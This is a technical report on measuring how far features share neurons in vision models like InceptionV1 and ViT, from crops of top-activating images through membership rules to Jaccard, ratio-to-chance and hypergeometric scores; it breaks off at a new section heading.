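# Measuring feature overlap between neurons in vision models from top-activating examples

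## Neurons, features and the images that activate them most

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from the pixels of an image, such as the name of the main object in a photograph. It is made of layers, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Each neuron produces numbers that measure how strongly parts of the image match some pattern, and the next layer uses those numbers as its input instead of the pixels. The network learns the patterns during training on a large collection of images, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they are.

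One way to study a network is to examine its neurons one at a time, an approach borrowed from neuroscience. Black, Sharkey and colleagues, of the AI company Conjecture, note that neuroscientists using it found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small patches of motion, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, and cells higher in the visual system that respond to faces. Artificial networks also contain neurons about as specific as these, along with neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things.

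A feature is a visual property that a model may represent, such as a curve, dog fur or the colour red. To measure the overlap between two features, a researcher lists the neurons in one layer that respond to each feature and counts the neurons that appear on both lists. Overlap matters because a network whose features share neurons can't be understood one neuron at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a neuron that has five meanings and feeds another neuron with five meanings. The link between them amounts to 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

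### Neurons and activation maps

Much of the early work on single neurons used InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It is a convolutional network, in which each neuron is a small filter of weights. The filter covers a window of the previous layer's output, say 3 by 3 positions, multiplies every value in the window by a weight and adds up the products. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function then replaces negative sums with zero. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights at every position across the image. This gives each neuron a grid of numbers, called its activation map, with high values where the image contains the pattern the filter matches and low values or zeros elsewhere.

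Layer 4e of InceptionV1 (called mixed4e in some papers) has 832 neurons. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, each neuron has a 14 by 14 activation map, so one photograph yields 196 values per neuron and 163,072 for the layer. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which studies the same network, uses "neuron" for a single position on the map and "channel" for the whole map. This report uses "neuron" for the whole channel, because the weights are the same at all 196 positions.

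Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, for instance 16 pixels wide, instead of sliding filters over it, and turn each patch into a list of numbers (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Self-attention moves information between patches, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each patch's list separately. The MLP expands the list, applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and shrinks the result back to the original length. In ViT-Large, which has 24 layers, each patch has 1,024 numbers and the MLP expands them to 4,096.

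In a vision transformer, "neuron" usually means one of those 4,096 MLP units. The MLP applies the same weights to every patch, so each unit has one value per patch. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of values, the same size as the maps in layer 4e. A study may instead record the MLP's 1,024 outputs, which are a different, smaller set of units, so a count of shared neurons means little unless the reader knows which set the study used.

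### From a position on the map to a region of the image

A high value at one position of an activation map points back to a region of the image. In a convolutional network the value depends on a window in the layer below, each value in that window depends on a window in the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. The region of pixels that can affect the value is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a rule for its width:

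r(l−1) = s(l) · r(l) + k(l) − s(l)

Here k(l) is the width of the filter in layer l, and s(l) is its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. The calculation starts with r = 1 at the neuron's own layer and works backwards. For a filter of width 3 and stride 1 on top of a filter of width 7 and stride 2, the first step back gives 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 positions, and the next gives 2 · 3 + 7 − 2 = 11 pixels.

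For the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list, the rule gives a receptive field 91 pixels wide at layer 3b, fairly early in InceptionV1, and 427 pixels wide at layer 4e. The image is only 224 pixels wide, so a single high value in layer 4e can in principle depend on nearly everything in it, and the receptive field alone gives no reason to crop the image to one part.

Pixels in a neuron's receptive field do not all influence it equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's value with respect to that pixel, which is how strongly the value responds to a small change in the pixel. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the neuron along many paths through the network and pixels at the border along very few, so influence falls off from the centre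 roughly as a bell curve. The width of this curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. The effective receptive field, the region with most of the influence, is therefore a smaller fraction of the full field in deeper networks. The proof covers simplified networks, several of them with random weights, and Luo and colleagues also found that the effective field can grow during training. The result still supports the usual practice of cropping a patch around the position with the high value, but it does not give an exact border. The researcher chooses the crop size, and something just outside the crop may have added to the activation.

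In a vision transformer, the link between position and region is weaker. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that only the MLP layers are local, while self-attention is global. After the first attention step, the value at one patch can depend on any other patch. A crop around the patch is a sensible first guess at the cause of a high value, but the cause may lie outside the crop.

### What the top-activating crops look like

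The top-activating crops of a neuron are the image regions, out of a whole dataset, on which its activation is highest. Researchers use them because they are easy to collect, consist of real images and require no prior guess about what the neuron responds to. The main alternative is optimisation, which starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the neuron's activation is high. *Feature Visualization* compares the two methods. Optimised images separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If every real crop shows a boat on water, for example, researchers can't tell from the crops whether the neuron responds to the boat or to the water. Real crops show more variety, however, since optimisation tends to return one extreme example.

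For a neuron that responds to one feature, the crops have something visible in common. The best-studied cases are the curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1, which respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues report that the images with the highest activations reliably contain a curve at the neuron's preferred angle, while images with moderate activations contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. A circle of that radius is 120 pixels across, wider than the 91-pixel receptive field, so a neuron in this layer can respond to an arc but not to the full circle.

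In later layers the common element can be harder to spot, because one feature may look different from image to image. One neuron in layer 5a, for example, responds to several kinds of ball. An image adjusted for another neuron, in layer 4a, had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. A wider set of adjusted images and the real crops suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. One of the crops showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, and a researcher who dismissed it as noise would have given the neuron the wrong label.

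A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, so its top-activating crops fall into separate groups. The standard example is neuron 55 of layer 4e, for which some crops show cat faces and others show the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues conclude that no common factor, such as headlights resembling eyes, explains both groups, because they find cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the adjusted images, but no shape shared by all of them. They judged this by eye, but the judgement is fairly convincing.

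Two papers label this well-known neuron differently. *Feature Visualization*, which described it first, lists cats, foxes and cars, while *Zoom In* lists cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Someone who treats a cat's face and legs as one feature would count only two features in *Zoom In*'s list. The number of features attributed to a neuron therefore depends partly on who sorts the crops and how finely.

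Neurons like this are not rare. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes the first ones in layer 4d, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, names three separate lines of work in which researchers found vision neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. According to Black and colleagues, researchers usually find them by noticing distinct groups among the top-activating examples. This method is better at finding polysemantic neurons than at ruling them out, because a second feature that produces only middling activations will not appear among the top crops. Olah and colleagues concede that even the curve detectors, for which they have seven kinds of evidence, might still respond to some rare second stimulus.

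### Features as directions

If one neuron can respond to several features, a feature can't be described simply as "the neuron for it". Features are usually described instead as directions in a layer's activation space. This space has one dimension per neuron, so layer 4e's has 832, and the values of all the layer's neurons at one position are the coordinates of a point in it. A direction is a fixed proportion among the neurons' values. A feature with a neuron to itself lies along that neuron's axis, and a feature that involves several neurons points between the axes. When several features are present at once, their directions add up, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

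Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the idea that features correspond to directions is a hypothesis, though one with a good deal of evidence behind it. They use the word "neuron" only for axes that the architecture singles out, typically by applying an activation function such as ReLU to each axis separately. In a transformer MLP with 4,096 inner units and 1,024 outputs, only the inner units are neurons by this definition.

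Suppose a layer has only two neurons, A and B, and must represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 |
| car | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Three features in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and the direction for "car" lies halfway between the other two. Representing more features than a layer has dimensions, along directions that are not all orthogonal, is called superposition. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the products. An image of a car gives A = 0.7 and B = 0.7. The reading for "car" is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, as it should be, but the reading for "cat" is 0.7 even though there is no cat in the image. This unwanted reading is called interference.

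The next layer can remove this interference. If it subtracts 0.8 from every reading and ReLU sets negative results to zero, the car image leaves 0.18 for "car" and nothing for "cat" or "dog", and an image of a cat leaves 0.2 for "cat" and nothing for the others. This fails when a cat and a dog appear together. Both neurons then have the value 1, so the reading for "car" is 1.4, and subtracting 0.8 leaves 0.6 for "car" even though the image contains no car. Superposition causes little interference only when features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time, so few are present together. It also causes less interference in large layers than in this one, because a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles.

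Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more than two when the features were sparse, with some interference between them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) name superposition as one potential cause of polysemantic neurons, but not the only one. They look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary.

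### Two ways to count shared neurons

Reading down a column of the small table gives the number of features that one neuron serves. Neuron A, for example, serves two features, "cat" and "car". Comparing two rows gives the number of neurons that two features share. "Cat" and "car" share one neuron, "dog" and "car" share one, and "cat" and "dog" share none.

The first kind of count, from a neuron to its features, revealed the cat-and-car neuron of layer 4e. Olah and colleagues also describe a case that starts from a feature. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the "car" feature over neurons that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs. A researcher who examined any one of those neurons would find a dog detector with some cars among its crops. Seeing how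 far the two features overlap would require comparing the full list of neurons for "car" with the full list for "dog".

For a fixed set of features, the number of features each neuron serves determines the total number of shared neurons, summed over all pairs of features. A neuron that serves n features is shared by n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so adding this number over all neurons gives the total. The total doesn't determine how the shared neurons are distributed among the pairs. If ten neurons serve two features each, the total is always ten, but all ten may be shared by the single pair "car" and "dog", or each may be shared by a different pair.

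## From image crops to an overlap score, step by step

A trained network comes without a list of the neurons that respond to dog fur, so a researcher has to build that list from images before comparing it with the list for car wheels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, worked out most of the steps, although their aim was to name neurons one at a time and not to compare features. With a membership rule and a count added, the procedure looks like this:

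1. Choose a layer and a dataset of images.
2. Run every image through the network and record each neuron's activation at every position. For each neuron, keep the k highest values, at most one per image.
3. For each of these values, cut out the region of the image that produced it.
4. Decide which features each crop shows.
5. Put a neuron into a feature's responsive set if it satisfies a stated rule.
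6. For each pair of features, count the neurons that are in both sets.

If R(f) is the responsive set of feature f, the raw overlap score of features f and g is |R(f) ∩ R(g)|, the number of neurons in both sets. Step 6 only involves counting, but the earlier steps all involve choices, and some of these add or remove shared neurons even when the network stays the same.

### Choosing and ranking the images

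The dataset limits which features the top images can show. If it contains no car wheels, a neuron that responds to wheels will still have k top images, but they will show whatever else activates it most. Zhou and colleagues used about 200,000 images, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects, to compare two networks of the same design. In a late layer, object photographs made up 78% of the 100 highest-ranked images for the network trained on objects but only 24% for the network trained on scenes, a difference that would not have appeared in a dataset of objects alone.

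Each image contributes only one value because neighbouring positions on an activation map depend on nearly the same pixels. Without this limit, a single photograph of a large dog could fill a dozen of the k places. The usual solution is to rank images by the maximum of the map, as *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) does to select the top 100 images for each neuron. Ranking by the sum would favour textures that fill the picture over small objects.

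A dead neuron, whose ReLU outputs zero for every image, has no top images, but a sorting program will still return k of them, often the first k files in the folder. If the files are sorted by class, every dead neuron will seem to respond to the same thing. Dropping any neuron whose k-th highest value is zero prevents this.

A neuron that is active on almost every image has the opposite problem, since brightness or contrast may decide its ranking more than content does. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, deals with this by rescaling 1.2 million photographs to the same overall pixel strength within each neuron's receptive field before running them through a computer model of that neuron. The study also collects the images with the lowest responses, because many of these neurons have a baseline activity that certain features reduce. A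 ReLU neuron has no values below zero, so a list of its lowest responses would be of little use. The 1,024 outputs of a transformer's MLP can be negative, however, and a list of top images covers only the positive part of their range.

### Cutting out the crop

For a convolutional network, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* also gives the edges of the receptive field along one axis, for map position i counted from zero:

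left edge = i · S − P, right edge = left edge + r − 1

Here r is the width of the receptive field, S is the product of the strides of all layers, and P is the total padding, the border of blank pixels that the layers add around the image. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, the code library *receptive field* lists r = 483, S = 32 and P = 239. A 224-pixel image gives a final map seven positions wide. The field of position 0 runs from pixel −239 to 243, and that of position 6 from −47 to 435. All seven fields cover the entire image, so the receptive field is too large to serve as the crop, as it also is in layer 4e of InceptionV1.

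Zhou and colleagues measured the region that affects a neuron's activation instead of calculating it. For each of a neuron's top images, they made about 5,000 copies, each with a different 11-by-11-pixel patch covered, and recorded how much the activation changed. They then centred the resulting maps on the position of the highest activation and averaged them over the neuron's top images. In the last convolutional stage of their scene classifier, the calculated field was 195 pixels wide and the measured one about 72, so the measured field covered roughly a seventh of the area. With 60 images for each of 512 neurons, the method takes more than 150 million runs of the network.

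Dreyer and colleagues use attribution, which needs only one backward pass per image. It divides the neuron's highest activation among the pixels according to how much each contributed, which gives a map of the image. They smooth this map, scale it so that its maximum is 1, and crop the image to the area where the map exceeds 0.01. The crop therefore depends on the image, whereas the covering method uses the same averaged region for all of a neuron's images. When the crop will be fed to another model, they don't black out the irrelevant pixels inside it, because that model may not have been trained on images masked this way.

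A crop can be too wide or too tight. *PURE* includes a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, in photographs that contain varying unrelated objects, such as aeroplanes and boats. Someone who labels the full photographs will conclude that the neuron also responds to some of these objects. A tight crop removes them, but it may also remove context that helped cause the activation. A researcher can test for this by altering the area outside the crop and checking whether the activation falls.

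Transformers add to the problem because their positions are less closely tied to regions of the image. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and found that high activations did not line up closely with the objects in the picture. They suggest that, besides self-attention, this may happen because the model uses unimportant background patches to gather information from elsewhere. A crop around such a patch could show only empty background. Covering parts of the image, or attributing the activation to pixels, is safer here because both methods trace the effect of the pixels even when the network has moved their information to another position.

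### Deciding what the crops show

Existing labels are the easiest source of feature names, but most of them apply to whole photographs. ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, has 1,000 classes, including dog breeds and kinds of car, but none for dog fur. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, get finer labels from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. These labels are as local as the activations, but the segmentation model's mistakes carry over into the responsive sets.

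Human raters can look at the crops directly. Zhou and colleagues showed paid online workers the 60 top regions for a neuron and asked them to name the common theme and mark the regions that did not fit it. To check quality, they added three images that workers had to reject before submitting their answers. This method works well for naming a neuron but badly for measuring overlap, because it allows only one theme. For the cat-and-car neuron in layer 4e, a worker might write "cats" and mark all the cars as errors. To measure overlap, raters need to mark which features from a fixed list are present in each crop.

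An image-text model such as CLIP can replace the raters by scoring how well each crop matches a phrase such as "dog fur". It is fast enough for a whole layer, but it tends to sort crops by object. *PURE* describes a neuron whose top crops show dog ears and toy windmills. CLIP separates the two groups, although the neuron seems to respond to the triangular shape they share. An overlap count based on CLIP's labels would list this neuron as shared between "dog ear" and "toy windmill". If "triangle" were on the list of features, the neuron would appear to have only one feature.

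None of the three sources of labels settles how to count a crop that shows several features. Suppose a neuron responds only to dog fur, and most of its crops show dogs on grass. If each crop counts toward every feature it shows, the neuron also enters the responsive set for grass. Fur and grass then appear to share neurons only because they occur in the same photographs. Counting only the largest feature in each crop prevents this, but it misses small features that caused the activation. A better test is to show the neuron fur without grass and grass without fur, if the dataset contains enough of both.

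### Three rules for the responsive set

The share rule uses only a neuron's top crops. A neuron belongs to R(f) if the fraction of its k crops that show f is at least some threshold. Zhou and colleagues used a threshold of 75% to select neurons with a reliable name, and around 60% of the neurons in each layer met it.

A 75% threshold is too strict for measuring overlap. If each crop has one label, a neuron's fractions for two features add up to at most 100%, so they can't both exceed 50%. Any threshold above 50% then gives an overlap of zero for every network. If crops can have several labels, a neuron can reach 75% for two features only when at least half of its crops show both, and we can't tell from those crops which of the two features the neuron responds to.

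If the threshold is low, some neurons will pass it by chance. For example, if 12% of all crops in the dataset show dog fur, a neuron whose ranking has nothing to do with fur will have about 7 furry crops among its top 60 on average. About one such neuron in twenty will have 12 or more, enough to meet a 20% threshold, so roughly 26 neurons in a layer of 512 could enter the set this way. The threshold therefore has to be well above the feature's frequency in the dataset, and common features need a higher one.

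The share rule also can't distinguish a correct feature from one that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active only on dogs and cats. All its top images show pets, and therefore animals, so both labels get a perfect share. In a test on real neurons, they took the correct label for each neuron and attached it to random further images until it was twice as common. A good measure should fall when this happens, but the share among top images did not fall for any neuron, because adding labels can't reduce the number of top images that have one.

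A high share also doesn't mean that the neuron responds to most examples of the feature. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) studied AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier whose last layers have one value per neuron for the whole image. In one of these layers, 59 of the top 60 images for neuron 1199 were monarch butterflies, a share of 98%. But the dataset had 1,241 images of monarchs, so the other 1,182 were below the cut, and 72 of those had an activation of zero. A small improvement is to weight each crop by its activation divided by the neuron's maximum, as *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) does when it averages a neuron's top crops into a single picture. A crop with half the maximum activation then counts half as much as one with the maximum, but images below the cut are still ignored.

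The mean rule instead starts with the feature: the researcher collects crops that show f and averages a neuron's activation over all of them. The neuron enters R(f) if this average exceeds a chosen percentile of its own activations over the whole dataset. With one fixed cut-off for the layer, a neuron that is strongly active on everything would enter every responsive set and be shared by every pair of features.

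The percentile has to be high for a neuron that is rarely active. Neuron 1199 had zero activation on more than 80% of the images, so its 80th percentile is zero and any average above zero would pass. The average can also be high for a feature that accounts for little of what the neuron does. Gale and colleagues looked for the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from all other images. More than 99% of the images above that threshold showed something other than a monarch.

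In practice, the share rule and the mean rule give very different results. Gale and colleagues calculated an index based on class means, (mean for the class − mean for all other images) / (sum of the two means), for more than 2,000 neurons in AlexNet's layer fc7. A value of 0.9 means the class average is 19 times the average for all other images. Of these neurons, 1,487 scored above 0.9, while only 14 had a share above 0.9 among their top 60 images. Responsive sets from the two rules could therefore differ in size by a factor of a hundred.

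The mean rule tends to err by picking features that are too narrow. If a neuron responds equally to all cats, its average on black cats is as high as its average on cats, so the neuron enters both sets. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a closely related score, the difference between the mean activation with and without the feature. When they randomly deleted half of a correct label's positive cases, the score fell noticeably for only about 60% of the neurons.

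The top-n rule ranks all the neurons in the layer by some measure of selectivity for f and takes the first n. *HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi, 2022) scores a neuron by how much it adds to a classifier that separates regions showing a concept from all other regions, averaged over random groups of partner neurons. It takes the 10 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in a layer of VGG-19, another convolutional classifier. In that layer, "bird" and "car" share neurons, and the classifier for "bird" also responds to the wheels of cars.

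The top-n rule makes raw counts easier to compare between pairs because every responsive set has the same size. However, the researcher chooses that size. With n = 10, if only three neurons respond to a feature, the rule still returns ten, and the extra seven may respond weakly to many things, which makes them likely to appear in other sets too. If fifty neurons respond, the rule leaves out forty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't show how many neurons are responsible for a concept. A mean rule that uses a percentile of the layer's neurons, instead of the neuron's own activations, has the same weakness, since the top 5% of a layer's neurons is also a fixed number.

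Of the three, the mean rule with a high percentile seems the best default for measuring overlap, since it doesn't make features compete for places among the top crops or fix the size of the set. Replacing the average with a measure that also penalises activity where the feature is absent is a stronger option. Bau and colleagues count the positions where a neuron is in the top 1% of its activations and the concept is present, then divide by the number of positions where either is true. This ratio passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, as did the ordinary correlation between activation and label. However, such measures require labels for every image, including the many on which the neuron is inactive.

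Bau and colleagues then label each neuron with only its best-matching concept and ignore matches below 4%. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to find out what individual neurons detect. It would not work for measuring overlap, because each neuron could belong to only one responsive set, so no two features would share any neurons. Each neuron has to belong to the set of every feature whose match with it passes the cut-off.

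Some researchers judge a neuron by its effect on the network's output instead of its activation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the class score in at least 75% of the class's images. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, 3% is about 60 times an equal share. The paper's supplement states that these thresholds are handpicked. A neuron may respond strongly to dog fur and still have little effect on any class score, so sets built this way can't replace sets based on activation.

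### Counting the shared neurons

For example, a layer might have 512 neurons, the size of the last convolutional layer that Bau and colleagues studied. If steps 1 to 5 give 40 neurons for dog fur and 30 for car wheels, with 8 in both sets, then 32 neurons respond to fur but not wheels, 22 to wheels but not fur, and 450 to neither. The raw overlap score is 8, which is a fifth of the fur neurons but slightly more than a quarter of the wheel neurons. The percentage depends on which feature's neuron count it is divided by, and normalised scores exist partly to remove this ambiguity.

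Now suppose the sets came from the share rule with k = 60, one label per crop and a threshold of 20%, which is 12 crops. The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Crops needed out of 60 | Dog fur | Car wheels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| 35% | 21 | 27 | 21 | 4 |
| 50% | 30 | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| 75% | 45 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

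All the sets shrink as the threshold rises, but the overlap shrinks faster because a shared neuron's 60 crops are split between fur and wheels. Shared neurons make up 20% of the fur set at the lowest threshold, 15% at the next and 6% at 50%. A neuron with 40 crops of fur and 13 of wheels counts as shared at the lowest threshold and as a pure fur neuron at the next two. At 50%, the only neuron left in both sets has exactly 30 crops of each, and it would drop out of both if the minimum were 31. Someone who reported only the bottom row would conclude that the network keeps fur and wheels apart, although only the threshold differs between rows.

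A researcher should therefore fix the threshold before looking at the counts, or report the counts for several thresholds. It also helps to repeat the whole procedure on each half of the dataset, because a neuron that is shared in only one half was probably close to the threshold.

The count also treats all 8 shared neurons alike. Some may respond to fur and wheels as two separate things, and others to something that both contain, such as a dark, rough texture. To try to distinguish these cases, Hesse and colleagues record how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes to the shared neuron for each of two classes. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two records, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. One neuron in ResNet-50 was relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. This is just under their cut-off of 0.5, which is also handpicked,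 so they classify the neuron as polysemantic. Two breeds of dog would normally score much higher, because the same neurons in the previous layer would detect the fur of both.

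## How the overlap is normalised

The number of shared neurons has to be normalised because its meaning depends on the set sizes. Sharing 8 neurons is a large overlap for two sets of 10 but a small one for two sets of 200. In the running example, the dog fur set has a = 40 neurons, the car wheel set has b = 30, they share x = 8, and the layer has N = 512. Researchers either divide x by a measure of the set sizes, which gives a number between 0 and 1, or compare x with the count expected by chance, which also requires N.

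### Dividing by the sizes of the sets

The table gives four common scores for fur and wheels, and for an invented pair of sets with very different sizes: 100 neurons for fur in general and 10 for whiskers, again with 8 shared.

| Score | Formula | 40 and 30 neurons | 100 and 10 neurons | Maximum for 100 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | x / (a + b − x) | 8/62 = 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.100 |
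| Dice | 2x / (a + b) | 16/70 = 0.229 | 0.145 | 0.182 |
| Geometric-mean score | x / √(ab) | 8/34.6 = 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.316 |
| Overlap coefficient | x / min(a, b) | 8/30 = 0.267 | 0.800 | 1 |

The Jaccard index is the fraction of neurons in either set that are in both. The Dice coefficient divides the number of shared neurons by the average size of the two sets. The two scores always rank pairs in the same order, because Dice equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index. A pair scores high on either only if its sets are similar in size and share many neurons. If 100 neurons respond to fur and 10 respond to whiskers, the Jaccard index can't exceed 0.1, even if every whisker neuron also responds to fur.

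The overlap coefficient is the fraction of the smaller set that lies inside the larger one, so it reaches 1 whenever the larger set contains all of a narrow feature's neurons. The geometric-mean score falls between these extremes and equals the cosine similarity of two binary vectors that record which neurons are in each set. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to measure how many features two networks have in common.

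If both sets have the same size n, as under the top-n rule, the last three scores all equal x/n and the Jaccard index is x/(2n − x), so all four rank pairs in the same order. When the sets differ in size, the scores can rank pairs differently. In the table, fur and wheels have the higher Jaccard index and Dice score, while fur and whiskers score higher on the other two.

Which ranking is right depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is whether the same neurons represent fur and whiskers, the low Jaccard index is the better guide, because 92 of the 100 fur neurons don't represent whiskers. But someone who wants to detect whiskers separately from fur has only two neurons to work with, and the overlap coefficient of 0.8 reflects that. The overlap coefficient is less reliable for small sets. A feature with a single neuron can only score 0 or 1, and against a set of 100 in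 this layer it would score 1 by chance about one time in five. Reporting both fractions, 8 of 100 and 8 of 10, avoids the choice and takes no more space.

None of the four scores uses N, so none can show whether two sets share more neurons than unrelated sets would. Ecologists had the same problem when measuring how often two species live in the same places. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Jaccard index, Dice and the overlap coefficient all depend on how common each species is, which corresponds here to the size of each responsive set. Their follow-up, *CooccurrenceAffinity*, notes that a Jaccard index of 0.6 can occur with either a strong positive or strong negative association.

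Two pairs of neuron sets can have the same Jaccard index even if one pair overlaps more than chance and the other less. In a layer of 512 neurons, two sets of 40 that share 30 have an index of 30/50 = 0.6, and they share about ten times as many neurons as expected by chance. Two sets of 400 that share 300 also have an index of 300/500 = 0.6, but they share slightly fewer neurons than the roughly 312 expected for unrelated features. A strict membership rule is unlikely to produce sets that large, but a low threshold easily can.

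### Comparing with chance

Suppose someone picks the 30 wheel neurons at random from the layer. Each has a probability of 40/512 of being in the fur set, so the expected number of shared neurons, the chance overlap, is

μ = ab/N = 40 · 30 / 512 = 2.34

The observed count of 8 shared neurons is 3.41 times the 2.34 expected for unrelated sets. *Band-based similarity indices for gene expression classification and clustering* notes that ecologists have long used this ratio, which they call the Forbes coefficient. A ratio of 1 means that the features share as many neurons as unrelated sets would, and a ratio below 1 means that they share fewer.

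The ratio can't exceed N divided by the size of the larger set, because two sets can share at most all of the smaller one. Features with large sets therefore can't reach a high ratio, even when they overlap completely. The limit is 12.8 for fur and wheels but only 5.12 for the set of 100, and fur and whiskers, with a ratio of 4.10, are close to that limit.

A ratio of 3.41 could still be luck, because the expected count is so small. If the sets are random, the shared count follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Its variance is

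σ² = b · (a/N) · (1 − a/N) · (N − b)/(N − 1)

For fur and wheels, this gives a variance of 30 · 0.078 · 0.922 · 0.943 = 2.04, so the standard deviation σ is 1.43. The z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the overlap and the value expected by chance, is (8 − 2.34)/1.43 = 3.96, or about 4.0.

Adding up the exact hypergeometric probabilities for 8 or more shared neurons gives 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. This is much higher than the 1 in 30,000 or so implied by a z-score of 4 under a normal distribution, because a count with a mean of 2.34 has a longer upper tail. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses the same hypergeometric calculation to compare sets of ten components of a language model. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides software for exact and approximate tests of the Jaccard index.

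One chance in 900 is also weaker evidence when many pairs are compared. A list of 50 features has 1,225 pairs. If all the sets were random and about this size, we would expect one or two pairs to share 8 or more neurons. A researcher who checks all the pairs and reports the most striking one needs a much smaller probability than someone who chose fur and wheels beforehand.

### Comparing layers of different width

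Layers in one network can differ in width by a factor of four or more, and this affects the scores differently. The table's first row is the running example. The second row has the same sets and shared count, but in a layer of 2,048 neurons. The third row is also for a layer of 2,048 neurons, but the sets and the shared count are four times larger.

| Layer | Sets | Shared | Jaccard | Chance overlap | Ratio | z-score |
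|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 40 and 30 | 8 | 0.129 | 2.34 | 3.41 | 4.0 |
| 2,048 | 40 and 30 | 8 | 0.129 | 0.59 | 13.7 | 9.9 |
| 2,048 | 160 and 120 | 32 | 0.129 | 9.38 | 3.41 | 7.9 |

The Jaccard index is the same in all three rows. The ratio is four times higher in the second row because a random overlap becomes less likely as the layer gets wider. It returns to 3.41 in the third row, where the sets take up the same fraction of the layer as in the first. The z-score nearly doubles between the first and third rows, even though all the proportions match, because larger counts make the same proportional excess more certain. The z-score shouldn't be used to rank layers, since it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the overlap.

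Whether the second or the third row is the natural comparison depends on whether responsive sets grow with the layer, which the membership rule may determine in advance. Under a top-n rule with n fixed at 10, the sets can't grow, so chance overlap falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and a single shared neuron counts for four times as much in the wider layer. A rule that takes the top 5% of each layer makes the sets grow in proportion to it. A mean rule doesn't fix the set sizes, so any growth is an empirical finding. It is safest to report the Jaccard index, the ratio, and the set sizes as percentages of the layer.

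N has to be the number of neurons that could have entered the sets. If 112 of the 512 neurons are dead, chance overlap is 1,200/400 = 3.0 and the ratio drops from 3.41 to 2.67. The same problem is larger in a transformer's MLP. For sets of the same size, counting the 4,096 inner units of ViT-Large instead of the 1,024 outputs multiplies the ratio by four.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) goes further and pools all the layers of a network. It compares small sets of neurons that help to detect false answers in a language model. Two of these sets, with 13 different neurons between them, shared one neuron. If sets of the same size were drawn at random from the pool of 348,160 neurons, the probability of sharing at least one would be 0.0001. In a layer of 512, it would be about 7%. The small probability rules out a random draw from the entire pool, but hardly anyone would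 have expected a random draw, since any method that selects informative neurons will repeatedly pick from the same small part of the network.

### Neurons that respond to almost everything

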